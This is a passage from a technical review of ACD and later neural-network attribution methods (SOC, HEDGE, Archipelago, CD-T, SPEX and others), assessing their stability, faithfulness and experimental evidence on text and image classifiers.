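| Boundary | Searches using only the network's decisions | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| Gradient | Moves pixels along the gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | Moves pixels by the sign of the gradient | 0.590 | 0.131 |

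ACD's trees were clearly more stable than the occlusion trees under all five attacks. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of an image rather than spurious noise.

Alternatively, the trees may miss whatever changed the prediction. The noise may be spurious to a person, but it determined the network's answer, and ACD is supposed to explain the network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that an explanation that gives the same output for every input is perfectly stable, even if that output is nonsense. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption in the field that dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar explanations. By that standard, a high correlation between explanations from before and after a prediction changes could count against a method.

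Singh and colleagues' measure of stability makes it hard to choose between these readings. They compared the "0" trees from before and after the attack, and did the same for the "6" trees. Someone using ACD on the network's actual predictions would see the "0" tree before the attack and the "6" tree after it, and those could differ much more. The rankings also leave out the scores. The score at the top of an ACD tree equals the logit, so at least one of the two top scores must change when the prediction flips from 0 to 6. The scores of the patches could change enough to reveal the attack's effect even if the pixels joined in exactly the same order.

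Some of the correlation may also come from the shape of the digits. Most of an MNIST image is blank, and if the pixels in the pen stroke tend to join before the background, two images of the same digit will have similar rankings whatever the network computes. Ranking the pixels by brightness would have given a useful baseline. Occlusion's correlations are low, so not every scoring method gives stable rankings, but that doesn't establish how much of ACD's stability comes from the network.

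Large changes in an explanation can also be useful. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the occlusion scores of individual pixels are more spread out in adversarial images than in ordinary ones. They used this difference to detect attacks on MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs. The instability that looks like a weakness of occlusion in the ACD test may therefore contain information about the attack. Singh, Murdoch and Yu's code release includes an ACD demonstration titled "Detecting adversarial examples", but a tree that stays the same under attack would be little help with that task.

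## Tests by other groups and later methods, 2019 to 2026

Outside groups began testing ACD in 2019. Most of their objections concerned its scores, and one group adopted its clustering procedure.

### The case for context independence

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin and colleagues argue that an interaction score is meaningful only if each part's score excludes the effect of the other part. They therefore require context independence, meaning that a phrase must keep the same score when the words around it change. CD's averaging rule and ACD's bias split both violate this requirement.

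Their alternative scores a phrase p by its average effect across many contexts:

φ(p) = average of [s(sampled context with p) − s(sampled context without p)]

Here s is the network's output. A small language model trained on the same texts generates the contexts by filling the positions around the phrase with new words. In the hypothetical network that gives "good" a logit of 2 and "not good" −1.5, occlusion scored "good" at −1. If the language model proposes "a", "very" and "not" for the position before "good", removing "good" might lower the output by 2 after "a" and 2.5 after "very", and raise it by 1 after "not". The average drop is about 1.2, so "good" gets a positive score.

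Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) applies this formula to the whole network and works with any model. Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's layer-by-layer split, but at each activation function, the phrase's contribution is the average change it causes across the sampled contexts. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples per phrase and replaced only the ten nearest words, so more distant words in a long sentence can still affect the score.

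A score averaged over contexts no longer describes one particular review. Jin and colleagues accept this and class their approach as a global explanation of a model's average behaviour. If a network reacts oddly to "good" in one review, SOC's averaging removes that reaction from the word's score. The reaction can still appear higher in a tree, where "good" joins the words that cause it, which is a good argument for building trees from such scores.

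They compared the methods on an LSTM (82% accuracy) and on BERT (92%), a language model with the transformer design that was then replacing LSTMs. Both classified SST sentences as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each method's phrase scores and the human phrase labels:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.565 | 0.663 |
| SCD | 0.566 | 0.602 |
| Phrase fed to the network alone | 0.559 | 0.489 |
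| GradSHAP (scores single words) | 0.540 | 0.599 |
| Occlusion | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| CD | 0.473 | 0.307 |
| ACD | 0.186 | 0.370 |

ACD's LSTM result is very low, but the version tested may differ from the one Singh, Murdoch and Yu used. Jin and colleagues may have applied ACD's ReLU rule to every activation function, as their description of the method implies. If so, a phrase would get credit for half-opening LSTM gates it had no influence on, because those gates use the sigmoid function, which turns 0 into 0.5. No CD rules had been published for attention, the transformer's central operation, so the CD and ACD figures in the BERT column depend on an adaptation.

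Context dependence probably doesn't explain ACD's low correlation on the LSTM. Jin and colleagues repeated the test with scores averaged across the test set, which should remove much of the variation that context causes. CD's correlation for single words rose from 0.623 to 0.696, but ACD's for phrases rose only from 0.186 to 0.211. Comparing occlusion with SOC, which adds sampled contexts, gives better evidence that sampling helps. Sampling raised the correlation by 0.08 on the LSTM and 0.25 on BERT.

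As in CD's own phrase tests, agreement with the SST labels doesn't show that a method is faithful to the model, and it favours methods that ignore the rest of the sentence. GradSHAP beat both CD and ACD even though it can't represent interactions.

Feeding only the phrase to the network did almost as well as SOC on the LSTM. To show the risk in this shortcut, Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM with extra examples in which isolated words had the wrong label. Its accuracy on sentences stayed the same, but the shortcut's phrase correlation fell to 0.09, while those of SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55.

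They also repeated the trust-ranking task from the ACD study. On SST, people ranked SOC's explanations of BERT above ACD's (p < 0.05). Every explanation used the grammatical parse tree supplied with the dataset, so the experiment compared ACD's scores with SOC's but did not test ACD's clustering.

No such trees existed for a second task, naming the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence, so Jin and colleagues used ACD's clustering procedure with their own scores in place of CD's. People ranked SCD's trees well above CD's (p below 10⁻⁶). In one example, the clustering picked out "a sister" followed by a person's name as the pattern behind the label "siblings". ACD's search was therefore useful with other scores, as Singh, Murdoch and Yu had said it could be.

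### Splitting from the top down

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, proposed a method called HEDGE that builds the tree in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text, cuts it where the two sides interact least, and keeps cutting the pieces until only single words remain. For neighbouring pieces A and B, the interaction is

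f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

where f is the probability of the predicted label when padding replaces the missing words. HEDGE takes a Shapley-style weighted average of this quantity with different combinations of nearby pieces present. Context therefore enters the interaction score deliberately, because Chen and colleagues hold that words interact differently in different surroundings. The importance score of each piece, by contrast, comes from the network's output on that piece alone.

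HEDGE's published formula picks the lowest signed interaction, which causes the same problem as signed ranking in ACD. A strong interaction that counts against the predicted label has a large negative value, so HEDGE would cut it first.

Chen and colleagues argue that merging from the bottom accumulates errors, because the lowest level has the most features and therefore the least accurate interaction scores, and every later merge builds on them. Their evidence is one negative review, "a waste of good performance". The top-down version isolated "waste of good" midway, while a bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. Both versions used HEDGE's interaction scores, so the comparison did not test ACD. Top-down splitting can also fail, because a phrase split by an early cut never appears in the tree.

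Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with ACD directly, using the code ACD's developers had released, which makes this a fairer test of ACD than the SST correlations. For each review, they took the highest-scoring phrase, scattered its words at random through the rest of the text and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They call the average drop over 100 shuffles the cohesion score. On the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 for SST and 0.050 for IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. The differences are about 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points of probability. Scattering a longer phrase disturbs more of the text. Chen and colleagues note that both methods can select very long phrases, but they describe no limit on phrase length in this test.

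ACD did much worse in a guessing test. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the top-scoring word or phrase that each method chose from 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. This time the phrases had at most five words.

| Method | Share of guesses matching the model |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave one out | 0.82 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
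| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples. With 100 reviews, the standard error of ACD's figure is about 5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain why it is 21 points below HEDGE's, though chance could easily explain HEDGE's lead over LIME.

Guessing the model's prediction is a more informative task than ranking explanations by trust, because it has a right answer. But the task favors HEDGE, whose importance score selects the words that, on their own, make the model most confident in the predicted label. The workers also saw one short extract and no tree, and LIME's strong result with single words suggests that the task rarely required understanding how phrases combine.

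Chen and colleagues also ran a test that relies on the network's output rather than on human readers, deleting the 20% of words that each method scored highest. On SST, the LSTM's probability for its original prediction fell by 0.458 with HEDGE, 0.441 with leave-one-out and 0.384 with CD. Chen and colleagues describe CD as the worst method, although KernelSHAP produced a smaller drop on SST, 0.360. The test covered only single words and didn't include ACD.

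Both ACD and HEDGE can join only neighbouring words. In *PE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) object that this misses pairs such as "even" and "sorrow" in "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness". Their method builds trees by joining words from anywhere in the sentence. They compared it with HEDGE and SOC but not with ACD.

### Should the scores add up to the prediction?

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, objected that CD, SCD and SOC don't guarantee complete group scores. Scores are complete if they sum to the network's output minus its output on a neutral baseline.

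In a tree of phrases, a phrase's score is intentionally allowed to differ from the sum of its words' scores, because the difference measures the interaction between the words. In the invented negation network without biases, the CD scores of "not" and "good" sum to 1 but the phrase scores −1, so the interaction is −2. If the scores at every level had to sum to the output, no interaction could appear. Jin and colleagues therefore list non-additivity as a requirement.

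Archipelago, the method that Tsang and colleagues propose, achieves completeness by first merging every set of features that interact. It would put "not" and "good" in one group and give the group a single score. The groups form a flat list and should no longer affect one another, so it is reasonable for their scores to sum to the output. A group can contain words that are far apart. Its score is the network's output with all other features set to the baseline, minus the output with every feature set to the baseline. Apart from that subtraction, this is the "build-up" score that the ACD paper used for comparison, and it relies on the network giving sensible outputs when most of the input is missing.

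Tsang and colleagues have a second requirement: if a function is a sum of separate pieces, each group's score should equal its own piece. Their counterexample for CD is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1

They assign the final 1 to x₂, whereas CD splits it between the two groups. CD's scores still sum to the output. The requirement also applies only to pieces that can equal zero, and the example doesn't meet that condition because ReLU(x₂) + 1 is always at least 1. Changing the final 1 to −1 would fix that, but nothing in the function determines which group a constant belongs to.

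The Archipelago experiments include no direct comparison with CD or ACD. On BERT, when only the highest and lowest 10% of scores were counted, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.836 with the SST labels, compared with 0.794 for SOC and 0.742 for SCD. The experiments also tested Archipelago on ResNet152, an image classifier.

### CD scores in training and in transformers

ACD's developers mostly carried its scoring rules forward without the tree. In their 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues describe a way of using CD scores to correct a network during training, called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The user specifies what the score of certain feature groups should be, and training minimises

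prediction error + λ × sum of |β(group) − target|

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They tested it on MNIST digits coloured so that each digit had its own colour in training, with the colours inverted in the test set. An ordinary network learned the colours and got 0.2% of the test images right. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so CDEP penalised the CD scores of single pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing and at most 10.0% for two penalties based on gradients. The network still misread most of the digits, but the penalty did change what it relied on, which is some evidence that CD scores are connected to the network's actual computation.

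In the chapter, Singh and colleagues also tested the methods on generated data in which one frequency of a signal determined the label. They trained a small ReLU network on the data and checked whether each method gave that frequency the highest score. CD failed 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for integrated gradients and 4.0% for SHAP, a Shapley-based method. This result supports CD's scores for single features, but the test didn't cover groups or interactions.

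*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended CD to transformers. Yu was again among the developers. The method, CD-T, is designed to find circuits, the internal components behind a particular behaviour. The components here are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares queries with keys, uses the softmax function to turn the results into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values using those weights.

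CD-T splits each of these steps into β and γ:

1. Compute the β and γ parts of the queries, keys and values with ACD's bias rule.
2. Multiply the β part of the query by the β part of the key to get the β part of their match. Everything else goes to γ.
3. Apply softmax to the β part of the match alone. The difference from the true weights goes to γ.
4. Multiply the β weights by the β values. The rest of the head's output goes to γ.

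Step 3 follows the same principle as ACD's ReLU rule, but unlike ReLU, softmax gives nonzero output for zero input, because its weights always sum to 1. Suppose an attention head weights two positions, and context alone gives them match scores of 3 and 0. The true weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, but the β weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the component under study supplies a value of 1 at the first position, CD-T attributes 0.5 to it, although the head passes on 0.95.

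Hsu and colleagues search for a circuit by setting β to the difference between a head's activation and its average, then following that difference forward to the network's output. They keep the heads with the largest effect, look for earlier heads that affect those, and repeat, removing any that prove unnecessary. The method uses ACD's bias rule but not its clustering.

They tested CD-T on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand, including completing a sentence with the right person's name. The average ROC AUC was 97%, where a random ranking of heads would score 50% and a ranking that put every head in the hand-found circuit above all the others would score 100%. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an earlier method that tests components by replacing their activations, often took hours. A third method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ran about as fast as CD-T and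 was only slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

CD-T's circuits reproduced the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP's on all three tasks, but circuits found by hand did better than either at the same size. Hsu and colleagues tested whether a CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits. This test doesn't measure how much more faithful the circuit was, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that the circuits are "80% more faithful than random circuits".

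### The search for interacting groups

Yu and other Berkeley researchers also returned to ACD's original problem of finding which inputs matter together, using methods that rely on neither CD nor ACD's clustering. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as a black box. It masks different parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a formula that predicts the output from the mask. The formula, a Fourier transform, has one coefficient for every possible group of features. It adds the coefficient if an even number of the group's features are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. For the hypothetical "not good" network, the pair's coefficient is −0.75, a quarter of the interaction of −3.

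A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, but usually only a few are large. SPEX uses masks that sort the coefficients into bins and measure the total of each bin, so many bins contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurement with shifted masks. In a bin with one large coefficient, each shift either flips the sign of the total or leaves it unchanged, and the pattern of flips identifies the group of words that coefficient represents. An error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy radio signals, lets SPEX identify the words even when the measurements are imprecise.

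SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the pair "never" and "fails", while single-word methods give each word its own positive score. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicts a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods.

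The method needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word input. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of features had an important coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually did too. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they listed the most important groups and checked how often removing one feature from a listed group gave another group on the list. The average rate was consistently above 80%. Part of that is automatic, because removing the word from a single-word group leaves the empty group, which counts as a full success whenever the empty group is on the list.

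ProxySPEX uses this pattern by training gradient-boosted trees, a fast conventional model that adds features one at a time, to predict the language model's outputs on masked inputs. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues tested it on inputs of up to 512 words and on models including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Their finding is also relevant to ACD's greedy search, which can miss a group whose parts have no importance of their own. Such groups should be uncommon if interactions are usually hierarchical. The finding doesn't address ACD's restriction to neighbouring features, since a subgroup in ProxySPEX can come from anywhere in the input.

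*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) shares ACD's aim for images but uses none of its components. The method starts from an influential pixel and adds others that interact with it, as measured by second derivatives of the network's output. A separate segmentation model keeps each set within one region of the picture. H-Sets works with individual pixels on ImageNet photographs, whereas ACD had to start from 14-by-14 blocks. Second derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Mehrotra and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they look for interactions. The method produces a handful of separate sets instead of a tree. The sets' scores are never negative, so H-Sets can't show that a group of pixels counts against a label.
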